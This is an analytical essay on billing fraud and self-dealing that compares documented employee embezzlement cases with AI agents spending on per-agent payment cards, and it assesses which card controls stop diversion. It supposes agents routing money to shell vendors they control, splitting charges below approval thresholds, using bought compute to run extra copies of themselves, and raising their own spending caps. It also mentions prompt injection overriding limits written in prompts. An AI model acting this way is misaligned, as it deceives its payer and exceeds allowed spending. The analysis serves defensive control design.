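# Fictitious Vendors and Self-Dealing under Controlled Budgets: Employees, AI Agents and Per-Agent Cards

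## How a card payment works and where a spender could pay itself

A billing scheme is a fraud in which someone makes an organisation pay for goods or services that are fictitious, overpriced or for private use. The simplest version needs only an employee with a company card and a vendor that the employee secretly owns. From December 2015 to July 2022, a secretary at a farmers' cooperative in Virginia charged $550,000 to her employer's credit cards in 506 transactions. She took the payments through an account she had opened at Square, a service that lets small businesses accept cards, and moved the money to her own bank accounts. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Centerville woman pleads guilty embezzling over half a million dollars*, she kept renaming the Square account after travel companies and the like, so that the charges looked like approved expenses on the statements.

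Organisations now also give payment cards with hard limits to AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as purchases on someone's behalf with little step-by-step supervision. Whether those limits would stop an agent from doing what the secretary did depends on how card payments are processed. Below, the payer is the organisation or person whose money it is, and the spender is the employee or AI agent permitted to spend it. Self-dealing means spending the payer's money with a payee that the spender controls or benefits from, without the payer's informed consent.

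### One charge from start to finish

*Issuing for agents*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, includes a sample purchase in which an AI agent spends $99 at a business called Acme Supplies in San Francisco.

The agent's card comes from an issuer, the bank or firm that provides the card and approves or declines each charge. Acme gets its money through an acquirer, the bank that processes card payments for merchants and answers for them to the card network. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, passes messages and money between the issuer and the acquirer. To take cards, Acme needs a merchant account, which it can get directly from an acquirer or from a payment facilitator, a firm such as Square or Stripe that signs up many small merchants under its own arrangement with an acquirer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, describes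 this chain in its examiners' handbook *Merchant Processing* (2014) and states that the acquirer carries the risk because it is responsible for the facilitator and every merchant the facilitator brings in.

Authorisation happens first. Acme's checkout sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, the acquirer forwards them through the network to the issuer, and the issuer's approval or refusal returns the same way. Stripe lets the payer's own software take part in this decision. By default, the software has two seconds to answer before the card's preset rules apply. The sample message sent to the software contains the amount, the merchant's name, a category code, the city and the country. It can also include a risk score and the results of checks on the billing address and security code. It has no field for the owner of the merchant account, the bank account that will receive the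 money, or what Acme is supposed to deliver. The address and code checks are meant to catch stolen cards, so a spender who uses its own card at its own shop will pass them.

No money moves when a payment is approved. Acme's side then submits the final amount, the issuer pays the network, and the network pays the acquirer. This is called settlement, and according to Stripe it usually happens one to two days after authorisation. The final amount can differ from the approved one, for example because a restaurant adds a tip or a merchant charges the wrong sum. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant settles $92 against an approval for $75.

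The acquirer or facilitator then pays out the takings to the merchant's ordinary bank account, with the timing set by contract. The OCC notes that acquirers pay some merchants before the issuer's money has arrived, and it advises banks to keep the right to review a transaction for fraud before they release funds.

A chargeback reverses a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. The cardholder complains to the issuer, which posts a temporary credit and asks the merchant for proof. If the issuer upholds the complaint, it takes the money back from the merchant, and the acquirer pays if the merchant can't. US consumer rules give a credit card customer 60 days from receiving the statement to dispute a charge, though the networks may allow longer. For cards that Stripe issues, a dispute lapses if the payer doesn't submit it within 110 days of the charge clearing. The OCC says the acquirer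 can be exposed to chargebacks for up to 180 days.

All of this depends on someone on the payer's side complaining. In a billing scheme, the person who knows the most about the charge is the one who arranged it, and the cooperative's secretary was very unlikely to dispute her own invoices. By 2022, her early charges were years past all of these deadlines.

### Who knows what

The information that would expose a self-dealing charge is split among the parties to the payment. The facilitator or acquirer deals with the merchant account holder and sends the payouts, but has no particular reason to know who works for the payer. The issuer knows the payer and the card, but sees the merchant only as a short label. The payer knows who its spenders are and what it wanted to buy, and sees the same label on its statement. In the Square case, the secretary was both the cooperative's employee and Square's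 customer, and nothing in the ordinary course of a card payment connects those two facts.

The OCC notes that in networks such as American Express the card issuer and the acquirer are the same company. Stripe also both issues cards and signs up merchants. Such a firm could in principle compare the name on the card programme with the name on the merchant account, at least when the spender has used its real name. Stripe's guide to agent cards mentions no such check, though Stripe does offer risk scores that might flag an odd merchant in other ways.

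The merchant name on a card statement comes from the merchant's side of the payment. Visa's merchant data manual (2025) allows 25 characters for it and requires the name that the merchant displays most prominently to customers. A facilitator may put its own name first, separated by an asterisk, or show only the merchant's name, depending on which the cardholder is more likely to recognise. So a charge can appear on the statement with no sign that a facilitator was involved. A merchant that renames itself after an unrelated airline breaks these rules, but the issuer can't tell that from the name alone.

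The other part of the label is the merchant category code, a four-digit number that describes the merchant's main business, judged by annual sales. There are codes for hundreds of trades, including veterinary services and florists. Acquirers and facilitators assign them, and Visa requires facilitators to evaluate the business of every merchant they sponsor. According to an article in Digital Transactions, a trade publication, nearly half the codes in an average portfolio of merchants are missing or should be more specific. That figure is based on practitioners' experience, not measurement, and much of the problem is probably harmless vagueness, such as a shop filed under "miscellaneous". Still, it is a reason for caution about relying on the codes as a safeguard.

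### The usual controls

An amount limit caps each purchase or the total spent in a day, week or month, and the issuer declines any charge that would exceed it. A merchant lock restricts the card to one seller or a few. A category lock restricts it to merchants with certain category codes, so a travel-booking agent's card might work only at airlines and hotels. A single-use card stops working after one purchase or one task. An expiry closes the card at a chosen time. *Virtual cards for AI agents*, a post by Ramp, which sells such cards, suggests an hour for an order of office supplies and a year for a software subscription.

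The amount limit, the single-use card and the expiry work the same way whoever the merchant is. This makes them dependable, but they can only limit how much self-dealing occurs and how long it lasts. A category lock restricts who can be paid, but it relies on a category code assigned on the merchant's side of the transaction. If a facilitator accepts a shell vendor (a payee with a name and an account but no real business) as a travel agency, the vendor can charge a card that is open to travel agencies.

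Only the merchant lock concerns the particular payee, and its usefulness depends on what it matches and who picks the merchant. Stripe suggests that the payer's software compare the merchant's name or category with the agent's task, but a vendor with a well-chosen name would pass that check. Ramp describes a stricter lock, a substitute card number that works only at a specific merchant or web domain, so changing a vendor's name would not help a thief. In Ramp's account, the agent requests a card and proposes limits, permitted categories and an expiry, and the issuer then checks the request against the payer's policies. The lock is a real restriction if those policies name the permitted vendors, but if they only specify "software, under $200", an agent could presumably get a card for a vendor of its own.

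### Cards for AI agents in late 2026

A per-agent card is a virtual payment card issued to one AI agent with its own limits. It's an ordinary card in most respects, but software can fetch the number and use it at a checkout without a person, and the payer can trace every charge to a particular agent.

PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), a trade-press report from November, lists Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate as sellers of cards for AI agents. Mercury launched its version in August. Its chief executive, Immad Akhund, acknowledged in an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* that customers had already been giving its normal virtual cards to agents. Ramp's cards are in early access and run on Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's system for purchases by agents. Mastercard's counterpart is Agent Pay. Stripe supplies the parts for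 businesses that want to build their own agent cards. The Paypers' *Oobit launches programmable cards for AI agents* describes another product, which gives each agent its own card with hard caps that nobody can override at the moment of payment.

Card products for agents differ most in who may create a card. According to Mercury's help page, *Agent cards*, an agent can't make itself an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it, and a person sets the daily, weekly or monthly maximum. Corpay lets approved AI agents create virtual cards for company purchases within the company's existing controls, as Bacudo (2026) reports in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*. Mercury's rule protects the spending cap, since an agent that could create cards freely could spend past the limit on any single card, but it doesn't restrict whom the agent pays. PYMNTS reports that Mercury customers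 also control the eligible merchants and categories, whereas Mercury's help page describes only amount limits and promises finer controls later, so a buyer would do well to check which controls are available.

PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer gave them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Stripe gets agents' purchases through on a one-time virtual card. In Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, a person approves each request before the agent receives the card, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. This approval is a stronger control than any spending limit if the person checks who is being paid, but it removes much of the convenience of having an agent.

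### The argument

The case against relying on such cards has five premises.

1. Card controls check the amount, the time and the merchant's label, not who stands behind the merchant.
2. A spender can obtain or control a payee that the card will pay.
3. The money can leave the payee's account before anyone acts.
4. Nobody else reliably checks that the purchase was real.
5. AI agents will sometimes be inclined to do this.

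The conclusion is that a per-agent card caps the payer's loss but does not prevent the diversion. The cap follows from the amount limit alone, without any of the premises. The dispute is over whether the card prevents the diversion.

The way authorisation works largely establishes the first premise, with a strict merchant lock as the main exception. A purchase can be within a card's limit without being one the company approved. In an innocent example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, but the agent finds a cheaper seller and buys from it within the card's limit. A dishonest agent could exploit the same gap, and a low price from an unknown seller would look like good work.

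Ramp's figures, reported by PYMNTS, cover 50,000 businesses and show that companies using its agents to manage expenses saw out-of-policy spending events fall by 62% over two years. This may not count against the argument, because the figure includes only charges that somebody or something recognised as breaking the rules. The secretary's charges looked like travel bookings from a person whose job was to book travel, and a similar charge today might well be counted as compliant.

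The second premise held easily for the secretary, who opened her account on 30 November 2015 and made her first charge two weeks later. Whether it holds for an AI agent is an open question, since opening a merchant account may require an identity and a bank account that the agent lacks. The premise could also hold if the agent colludes with a real business that overbills and shares the gain.

The third and fourth premises depend on each other. The speed of the payout matters mainly when somebody checks the purchase late. If nobody ever checks, the spender can wait out a delay of a week or a month. The check also has to come from someone other than the spender. Stripe suggests that agents can scan transactions for anomalies, match charges to orders and file disputes without manual oversight. This is sensible for catching a merchant's mistakes, but it is no check on self-dealing if the agent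 reviews its own charges.

The fifth premise predicts behaviour, while the others describe an opportunity. It is also the one a payer could most easily worry about needlessly. If agents never want to divert money, none will exploit the gap, even though it remains open. But an outsider might. Mercury says its limits hold even for a "compromised or out-of-control agent", and someone who had taken over an agent could supply both the motive and the merchant account.

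A payer needs to refute only one of the five premises, and only for its own cards. A company that chooses its sellers itself and locks each card to one of them has dealt with the second premise for shell vendors, but not for colluding ones. A company whose warehouse confirms every delivery has partly dealt with the fourth.

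## Billing schemes and self-dealing: definitions and hard cases

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, sorts employee fraud into three branches: asset misappropriation (stealing or misusing the employer's resources), corruption, and false financial statements. Billing schemes are a form of asset misappropriation, and ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) divides them into three types.

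In the shell company type, the spender sets up a fake business and bills the employer for things it never supplies. The Virginia secretary's Square account, with its changing names, was a shell vendor. Joseph Wells, who founded the ACFE, described an earlier case in the Journal of Accountancy. A writer at an advertising agency paid $35 for a certificate that let him trade under another name, then used it to open a business bank account in less than half an hour. His first invoice was for $4,900, because the agency rarely looked hard at anything under $5,000. His girlfriend, who worked in the accounts department, entered the business as a vendor and put the invoices in the pile for payment. They took almost $700,000 in two years.

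Wells also describes a variant called a pass-through scheme, in which the shell company buys real goods and resells them to the employer at a mark-up. The employer receives what it ordered and loses only the mark-up, so the fraud is much harder to detect.

In a non-accomplice vendor scheme, the seller is a real business that doesn't know about the fraud. AGA's *Billing Schemes*, a guide from a US association for government accountants, describes employees who inflate a genuine invoice, pay it twice, or pay the wrong vendor and then intercept the refund. Company cards make refunds harder to intercept because merchants normally refund a purchase to the same card.

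In the simplest type, personal purchases, the spender buys something for private use from an honest shop and the employer pays. AGA notes that employees often use the organisation's credit card for this, because paying the card bill looks like settling an ordinary debt.

According to AGA, most billing schemes charge for services, because it is easier to hide that work was never done than that goods never arrived. Much of what an AI agent would buy (data, software, computing time) is also hard to check, because nothing physical is delivered.

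### What falls outside the category

In an expense reimbursement scheme, the employee claims repayment for fictitious or inflated business expenses. The money goes openly to the employee, so there is no vendor to disguise. In a payroll scheme, the employer pays false wages, either for hours nobody worked or to a "ghost employee" whom the fraudster has added to the payroll. A ghost employee serves much the same purpose as a shell vendor. ACFE's *How to Be a Fraud Fighter* notes that in both schemes the fraudster generally uses a false document or claim to get the employer to pay.

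Kickback schemes are hard to classify because they can fit two categories. If a real supplier overbills and shares the gain with the employee who approved the invoice, the ACFE classes the kickback as bribery, a form of corruption. It also treats buying from a supplier in which the employee has a hidden interest as corruption, under conflicts of interest. But its definition of a billing scheme includes inflated invoices, so the same fraud can easily count as both billing and corruption. A third of the 2026 cases involved both asset misappropriation and corruption. The billing figures alone therefore leave out some of what a spender could do with a colluding vendor.

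Some of these schemes are also self-dealing, which depends on whether the spender has a tie to the payee and whether the payer gave informed consent. Shell vendors, colluding vendors and hidden interests all qualify. Buying a television for private use from an ordinary shop is a billing scheme but not self-dealing, because the spender gains from the television and has no stake in the shop. A few of the cases below involve self-dealing but no billing scheme.

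### How often and how much

Billing schemes appeared in 508 of the 2,402 cases in the 2026 edition, or 21%. The median loss was $90,000, and the median scheme lasted 14 months before detection. Dividing the loss by the duration gives the ACFE's figure of about $6,400 lost per month. In the ACFE's detailed breakdown of 262 billing cases, a quarter cost $20,000 or less and a quarter cost $371,000 or more. The mean was $694,000, after the ACFE had limited the most extreme values. Examiners investigated these cases and chose to report them, so the data indicate what a known billing scheme costs, not how many employees commit one.

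The monthly figure is the most useful one for setting a card limit. A limit of $10,000 a month lets an agent spend more than the typical human scheme took in a month.

Billing is no longer the most common form of asset misappropriation, though people often call it that. ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2020) and *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) correctly ranked it first. Theft of noncash assets, such as inventory or confidential customer information, drew level in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), with 426 cases against 424 for billing, and moved ahead in 2026. Noncash theft had also led by one percentage point in the 2018 edition, at 21% of cases.

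| Edition | Billing schemes | Theft of noncash assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| 2018 | 20% | 21% |
| 2020 | 20% | 18% |
| 2022 | 20% | 18% |
| 2024 | 22% | 22% |
| 2026 | 21% | 23% |

The overall gap between billing and noncash theft has never been wider than three percentage points, and it may depend a good deal on where the surveyed examiners work. In ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), billing was well ahead in the United States (27.8% of cases against 16.8%), while noncash theft led in Western Europe (25.5% against 19.1%). A safer claim, true in all six editions, is that billing is the most common way of misappropriating an employer's money, as opposed to its goods or information.

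### The Colorado shell company

A recent federal case involved a shell company scheme on a much larger scale. A data management company in Colorado paid $1,949,023 to a shell contractor called Oracle Performance Tuning and Optimization (OPTO), according to *Former Executives Sentenced in $1.9 Million Fraud Scheme* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado.

Two men ran the scheme, and only one, the chief executive, worked for the company that paid. The other was a vice president at Arrow Electronics who oversaw the tuning of its Oracle databases, including work done by the chief executive's company. He created OPTO, a plausible name for a database-tuning business, and OPTO submitted 21 false contracts and invoices for work that nobody did. The chief executive approved the invoices and wired the money. The vice president kept about $874,000, which he spent on luxury cars,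 rent, credit card bills and other things, and the chief executive got more than $1 million.

The vice president and the chief executive hid their part in the scheme behind personal email accounts, other companies and fake identities. The vice president used his stepdaughter's identity to do business as OPTO. At his trial in May 2025, the data company's new chief executive testified that the company couldn't substantiate any work by OPTO or identify anyone who had worked for it. Tax records showed that OPTO had paid no salaries and issued no contractor forms. The jury convicted the vice president on six counts of wire fraud, and he received 46 months in prison. The former chief executive pleaded guilty and received 25 months.

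This was far from a typical billing scheme, since the loss was more than 20 times the median, but it tests both halves of the definition of self-dealing. The chief executive hadn't created OPTO, so he might have been cleared under a rule based only on who set up the vendor. He was self-dealing because he benefited. On paper, the company agreed to every payment because he approved them, but his approval can't count as informed consent when he was taking more than half the money. Consent has to come from someone on the payer's side who knows about the interest and doesn't share it.

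### What "self" means for an AI agent

Even for people, the "self" in self-dealing can include more than the individual. In a New Zealand case, an employee bought machinery for his company through an intermediary, although the company already had an approved supplier. His wife had set up and administered the organisations involved under his direction, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Undeclared conflicts of interest contribute to $2.2 million procurement fraud*. Having the paperwork in her name would not excuse him.

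Investigators can usually tie a person to a vendor through an address, a relative or a bank account. The auditor in Wells's advertising case found the accomplice by comparing vendors' addresses with employees' home addresses. An AI agent has no home address, and it's unclear at first what would count as the agent. It could be the underlying model, which thousands of unrelated customers may be using at once. It could also be one running copy of that model, or the whole deployed system with its instructions, memory and accounts.

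Both extreme definitions of an AI agent's "self" fail. If the self is the model, an agent deals with itself whenever it buys from a company whose software runs on the same model, which would include many innocent purchases. If the self is only the running copy, an agent could start a second copy, have it open an account, and pay it without that counting as self-dealing.

The definition avoids most of this by using control and benefit as its criteria. A spender controls a payee if it can direct the money after the payment, and it benefits if the money serves an aim of the spender's that isn't the payer's. Control is easier to check because it depends on who holds the passwords and keys. Benefit requires the agent to have aims of its own, and it is much less clear whether current agents do in any lasting sense. An agent without such aims could still control an account if somebody had set it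 up that way.

**An agent that pays a copy of itself.** Suppose an agent working for a publisher pays a copy of itself to translate a document. If the copy works for an independent translation company and the fee goes to that company, this isn't self-dealing, because the first agent neither controls the money nor gains from it. A payer might still want to know whether agents favour sellers that run on the same model. If the first agent can draw on the copy's account, the payment is self-dealing, even though two separate programs are involved.

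In the difficult intermediate case, the copy has its own account, which the first agent can't touch, but both copies would use the money for the same purpose, such as paying for their own continued running. This looks like the case of the employee and his wife, and it seems right to call it self-dealing, because the money serves the agent's aim whichever copy holds it. Whether the publisher loses money is a separate question. It loses nothing if the translation is good, needed and fairly priced, and the whole fee if there is no translation.

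**An agent buys a real service at a fair price from a tool it runs.** Suppose the agent pays two cents a file to a file-conversion service that it secretly operates, when other services charge the same. This is self-dealing, since the agent controls the payee and the payer doesn't know. It is also a pass-through scheme with no mark-up. The payer has received what it paid for at the market price, so there appears to be no loss.

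Some organisations ban such purchases without first establishing whether they do harm. Under the University of Illinois' *Conflicts of Interest* rules, staff can't use university purchasing cards to buy from a vendor with a prohibited or even a potential conflict of interest. The ban depends on the relationship with the vendor, and there are good reasons for it even when a purchase is only two cents. The agent chooses the quantity as well as the price and the seller, so it could convert a thousand files when the job needed a hundred, with every conversion fairly priced. The tool might also run on the payer's own servers, in which case the payer is buying something it has already paid for. The agent also no longer has a reason to switch if a rival drops its price to one cent.

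These are all ways a loss could arise later, or could already exist without showing up in the price, but a purchase can be self-dealing without any of them. Self-dealing depends on whose interests were behind the choice of seller, not on whether the payer gave up more than it got. The two usually occur together because people who secretly own vendors tend to want more than a fair return. But if the agent disclosed its interest and the payer agreed to a price of five cents, the payer would be worse off by three cents a file without any self-dealing.

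**An agent told to buy from its developer.** Suppose the company that built the agent has told it to buy market data only from the company's own data service, at twice the usual price, and the customer doesn't know. The customer loses money, but the agent doesn't control the data service or gain anything from the sale, so by a strict reading the agent isn't self-dealing.

The definition should treat whoever directs the spending as the spender, so a developer whose agent sends someone else's money to the developer is self-dealing. Similarly, if a junior clerk in the Colorado case had entered the wire transfers on the chief executive's orders, knowing nothing about OPTO, the chief executive would still have been the self-dealer. When the developer is an employee of the payer who built the agent and told it to pay his side business, this is an ordinary billing scheme carried out through an agent.

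Disclosure changes the answer, as before. A retailer's shopping assistant that buys only from that retailer isn't cheating anyone who knows what it is, even if the prices are poor. The undisclosed version matters for the five-premise argument because the motive comes from the developer, so the payer loses even if the agent is obedient and has no interest in money.

An agent might buy compute (rented processing time) that it needs from a large cloud provider in which it has no stake, then use some of it for its own ends, such as running an extra copy of itself, which the payer never asked for. The payment isn't self-dealing because the payee is honest.

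The payer's loss depends on how much the agent ordered. Suppose the payer's job needs 100 hours at $2 an hour. If the agent orders 120 hours and keeps 20 for itself, the payer has overpaid by $40. This is a personal purchase in the ACFE's sense, or as near to one as an agent can get. If the agent orders exactly 100 hours, finishes early and uses the remaining time for itself, the bill is unchanged. That is closer to what the ACFE calls misuse of a noncash asset, like an employee borrowing the company van at the weekend. It may cost the payer nothing, unless the provider would have refunded the unused hours or the payer had other work for them.

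This case is the hardest for anyone relying on a card. The merchant is genuine, the category is correct and the price is fair. Even a delivery check might pass, since the provider did supply 120 hours. To find the 20 excess hours, someone would have to know how long the job should have taken.

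## What a hard spending limit guarantees and what it leaves open

A per-agent card caps the bill. The companies that sell these cards have a good argument for relying on that cap, because the issuer enforces it and the agent cannot override it. But a card payment doesn't show whether a job needed 100 hours of computing or 120.

An agent's instructions can include a rule against spending more than $200, but to the model the rule is just more text. *Spend Controls for AI Agents* (Arvanaghi, 2026) points out that a confused model can break it. An outsider can also override it by prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent takes for a new instruction. If the card issuer enforces the limit, it declines the charge even when the agent has been confused or manipulated.

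Arvanaghi writes for Meow, which sells bank accounts and cards for agents, but researchers who don't sell cards say much the same. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a scheme for giving agents formal budgets, treats limits stated in a prompt as best-effort, because agents may ignore or exceed them. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. It recommends a cap at the service provider as the outermost safeguard, with further checks in the agent's own software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which deals with agents that pay from digital wallets, puts caps as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

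A card limit is also firmer than a budget in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. As *Agent Contracts* notes, software learns how many tokens a model has used only after the model has finished responding, so a single response can exceed the budget. A card issuer knows the amount of a charge before approving it, so it can refuse the charge.

When each agent has its own card, the payer can shut off one agent without disturbing the others. At Mercury, freezing or cancelling a card takes effect at once. Stripe also lets the payer attach an agent's identifier and an order number to a card, and every charge on the card then includes them. If ten agents shared one company card, somebody would have to work out which one made a bad purchase.

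A hard limit would have greatly reduced the Virginia cooperative's loss. Its secretary took $550,000 over 80 months, or nearly $7,000 a month. If the issuer had capped her cards at a combined $1,000 a month, she could have taken at most $80,000, and less if she had also used the cards for real travel bookings.

### The most a payer can lose

The guarantee fits on one line:

loss ≤ number of agents × limit per period × periods until detection

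Here each agent has a single limit on all its spending, and detection means that somebody notices and closes the card. A partial period counts as a full one, because an agent can spend its whole allowance on the first day.

If one agent has a limit of $1,000 a month and a scheme runs for 14 months, the median duration of the billing schemes in the ACFE's 2026 survey, the maximum loss is 1 × $1,000 × 14 = $14,000. The median loss in those cases was $90,000, more than six times as much. If 1,000 agents have the same limit and detection takes no more than a month, the maximum loss is 1,000 × $1,000 × 1 = $1,000,000.

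Both figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. The total would reach a million dollars only if all thousand agents diverted their whole allowance in the same month. That would be extremely unlikely for a thousand employees, though perhaps less so for agents that share one model.

An agent that has to do its job usually can't divert its whole allowance. If it needs $700 of its $1,000 monthly allowance for genuine supplies, and somebody would notice if they were missing, it can divert only $300 a month, or $4,200 over 14 months. A limit therefore protects the payer much better when it is set close to what the work really costs, but honest agents will then sometimes hit it and have to wait for a person to raise it.

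The formula bounds only the money charged to the cards. If an agent pays a shell vendor instead of renewing the company's server, the company loses both the payment and the server, and no card limit caps the cost of the outage.

The payer should also expect to bear the loss. Mercury makes the payer responsible for how its agent uses the card, just as a company is responsible for an employee's purchases. Ordinary dispute rights remain, but Mercury's process for stolen card details covers theft by an outsider, not by the payer's own agent.

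Spending can slightly exceed a card's limit. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the running total behind a monthly limit is best-effort and can lag by up to 30 seconds, so a quick burst of charges could exceed the limit. Tips and fees that the merchant adds later can also push spending over it. Closing a card doesn't cancel charges that the issuer has already approved. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that these always go through, normally within 24 hours but up to 31 days later for hotels, airlines and car rental companies. With an honest merchant these overshoots are small. A shell vendor would have a reason to look for them, but they are unlikely to matter as much as the number of agents or the months that pass before anyone checks the spending.

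### Resets, extra cards and shared budgets

Most spending limits reset on calendar dates. Stripe starts its date-based intervals at midnight UTC, so an agent with a $1,000 monthly limit can spend $1,000 just before midnight on 31 March and another $1,000 just after. A 14-month scheme that starts mid-month spans 15 calendar months, so it can cost $15,000 under the same limit. A daily limit of about $33 allows roughly the same monthly spending but only about $66 around a reset, though it would also block any single purchase above the daily limit.

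If a spending limit never resets, the maximum loss doesn't depend on how long fraud goes undetected. When the payer gives an agent $1,000 for a project and nothing more, the loss can't exceed $1,000, even if nobody ever checks. This kind of limit suits a task with an end better than a software subscription, which has to be paid every month.

Default settings also matter. A new Stripe card without a spending limit gets a default of $500 a day, which allows $15,000 of spending over a 30-day month.

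Splitting an allowance across many small cards doesn't lower the total an agent can spend, since ten $100 cards allow as much spending as one $1,000 card. The total rises if the agent can obtain more cards. Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that can issue their own cards once the payer allows it, with a cap per agent in addition to the caps on individual cards. Its sample limits are $5,000 a month per card and $10,000 a day per agent. Under those limits, one agent could issue 60 cards and spend $300,000 in a 30-day month, unless a lower cap on the whole account stopped it.

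To cap total spending, a limit must therefore be attached to something the agent can't create more of. Stripe offers a limit per cardholder, which applies across all of that cardholder's cards. But Stripe also lets a payer allow agents to create cardholders, and with that permission the limit per cardholder no longer caps the total. Capping the source of the money is safer. If a thousand cards draw on one prepaid balance of $50,000, the agents can't divert more than $50,000 before somebody tops it up, whatever the card limits add up to.

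The number of agents can change too, because many agents hand parts of a job to other agents. If an agent with a $1,000 budget starts nine helpers and each receives a copy of that budget, the combined limit becomes $10,000. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building teams of agents, instead deducts each helper's budget from the parent's, so two agents can't spend the same dollar. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget by giving a helper a negative one. The next version fixed this error, but other systems could plausibly have it.

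Agents can also pool money by paying the same vendor. Suppose 1,000 agents each pay $50 a month to one shell vendor. The spending ceiling is unchanged and no single card looks suspicious enough to investigate, but the vendor collects $50,000 a month. To catch this, the payer has to add up payments by merchant across all its cards, which limits on separate cards don't do. This is feasible at Stripe, where transaction records include a merchant ID as well as the merchant's name.

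### The agent must be unable to change its own limit

The formula assumes that the limit stays as the payer set it. This assumption fails if the agent can raise the limit, create cards outside it or reopen a frozen card, whether directly or with somebody else's password.

Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the leading AI models they tested would lift a spending cap the user had set if they could, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

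As written, Mercury's rules for agent cards meet this condition. Its agents can still create ordinary virtual cards, but they can't read the card numbers and so can't spend with them. At Stripe, much depends on the payer's setup, because the payer's software changes a card's limit by sending a request with the account's secret key. Stripe suggests that agents watch their budgets and ask for increases, but an agent that held the key could grant itself the increase.

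Meow's posts disagree about what enforces the spending limit. Arvanaghi says it is the card network, while Meow says elsewhere that it is the company's own gateway, before a charge reaches the partner bank. Either would work, provided that the agent can't change the settings or pay by a route that skips the check.

People can raise the limit for a dishonest agent too. Arvanaghi sensibly advises payers to start with one card and a low cap, and to raise the cap after watching the agent for a billing cycle. But if the agent has spent that cycle paying a shell vendor with a plausible name, the log will show small software charges within budget, which could look like a good reason to raise the cap.

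### Limiting an amount and limiting a use

A hard spending limit caps how much money can be spent but doesn't control what the money is spent on. Controlling that would require someone to know what the payer received in return, and the card issuer knows the exact amount of a payment but almost nothing about its use.

Ramp's cards let the payer set the price, seller and time of an agent's purchase but not the item, although Ramp advertises that the payer can define exactly what an agent buys. If a card allows one $400 purchase from a named electronics shop, the issuer would approve the purchase whether the agent bought the hard drive the payer wanted or a games console.

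Arvanaghi's post puts the total exposure on a sample card at $2,000 a month "if everything goes wrong". That amount is correct, and an agent with such a card can't send the company's payroll to a stranger, though it can still send a stranger up to $2,000 every month.

Once a payee has received the money and moved it to a bank account, the card's cap, permitted categories and approval rules no longer apply. Whoever controls the account can spend the money on anything, and the payer's records will not show what they buy. They can also spend it faster than the card allowed. An agent with a limit of $1,000 a month could never make a $14,000 purchase on its card, but a payee that had collected the full $1,000 every month for 14 months could make that purchase at once.

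This holds even when the payer loses nothing, as with the fairly priced file-conversion tool, because the agent still turns a restricted budget into money it can spend freely.

An agent with aims of its own would probably need computing time, so that is a natural thing to price. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by Ornn, a company that tracks computing prices, estimates the cost of running gpt-oss-120b on rented chips. Anyone can download and run this open-weight model. In Ornn's base case, which allows for idle time, a million output tokens cost between $0.29 and $0.98 in computing, depending on the chip.

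| Sum diverted | Output tokens it would buy | Years of non-stop writing by one copy |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.0 to 3.4 billion | 0.6 to 2 |
| $14,000 | 14 to 48 billion | 9 to 31 |
| $1,000,000 | 1.0 to 3.4 trillion | 650 to 2,200 |

The last column assumes a copy that writes 50 tokens a second, or about 1.6 billion a year. The real figures would be lower, perhaps much lower, because agents read far more text than they write and reading also takes computing time. Ornn's costs also assume that each chip serves many requests at once, which a single copy couldn't arrange. gpt-oss-120b is much less capable than the strongest models, which their developers don't offer for download.

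Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices plunged because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November, a diverted dollar therefore rented less hardware than in January but bought more model output. Even without these price changes, a thousand dollars would probably be better spent on model output than on renting chips.

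If an agent misspent its full $1,000 limit, most companies would lose little, but the same sum would be useful to a piece of software. Whether a payer should care about that difference depends on how likely agents are to want anything.

### What each control stops

Suppose an agent, or someone who has taken it over, controls a shell vendor called Harbor Cloud Tools. How hard that would be to arrange is a separate question. A payment facilitator has assigned the vendor merchant category code 5734, for computer software stores. The agent holds the sample card from Arvanaghi's post, which allows $2,000 a month and $500 per charge, only at software and cloud merchants. A person must approve anything above those limits or outside those categories.

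The amount limits stop an agent from emptying the account and reduce the damage from mistakes, such as an agent misreading an instruction and placing the same order forty times. Harbor Cloud Tools gets around them by keeping each charge below the approval threshold. Its four charges of $499 total $1,996, almost the whole monthly limit. The $4,900 invoice in the advertising case used the same method. A lower threshold would help, but it would interrupt the approver more often.

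The category limit is good at stopping personal purchases. An agent with this card can't buy gift cards or a television from an ordinary shop, because the shop's category code isn't permitted. The limit doesn't stop payments to Harbor Cloud Tools, which has a permitted code. Country limits, which Stripe and Meow also offer, fail in the same way if the vendor registers in a permitted country.

A merchant lock can stop a shell vendor completely, but only if the payer chooses the merchant. *How to Safely Give OpenClaw (or Any AI Agent) Spending Power* (2026) describes a card from Privacy, a virtual card company, that locks to the first merchant that charges it. This lock is a good defence against thieves who steal the number later, but it leaves the choice of merchant to the spender. If the agent first uses the card at Harbor Cloud Tools, the lock will keep the card there and block every honest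 seller.

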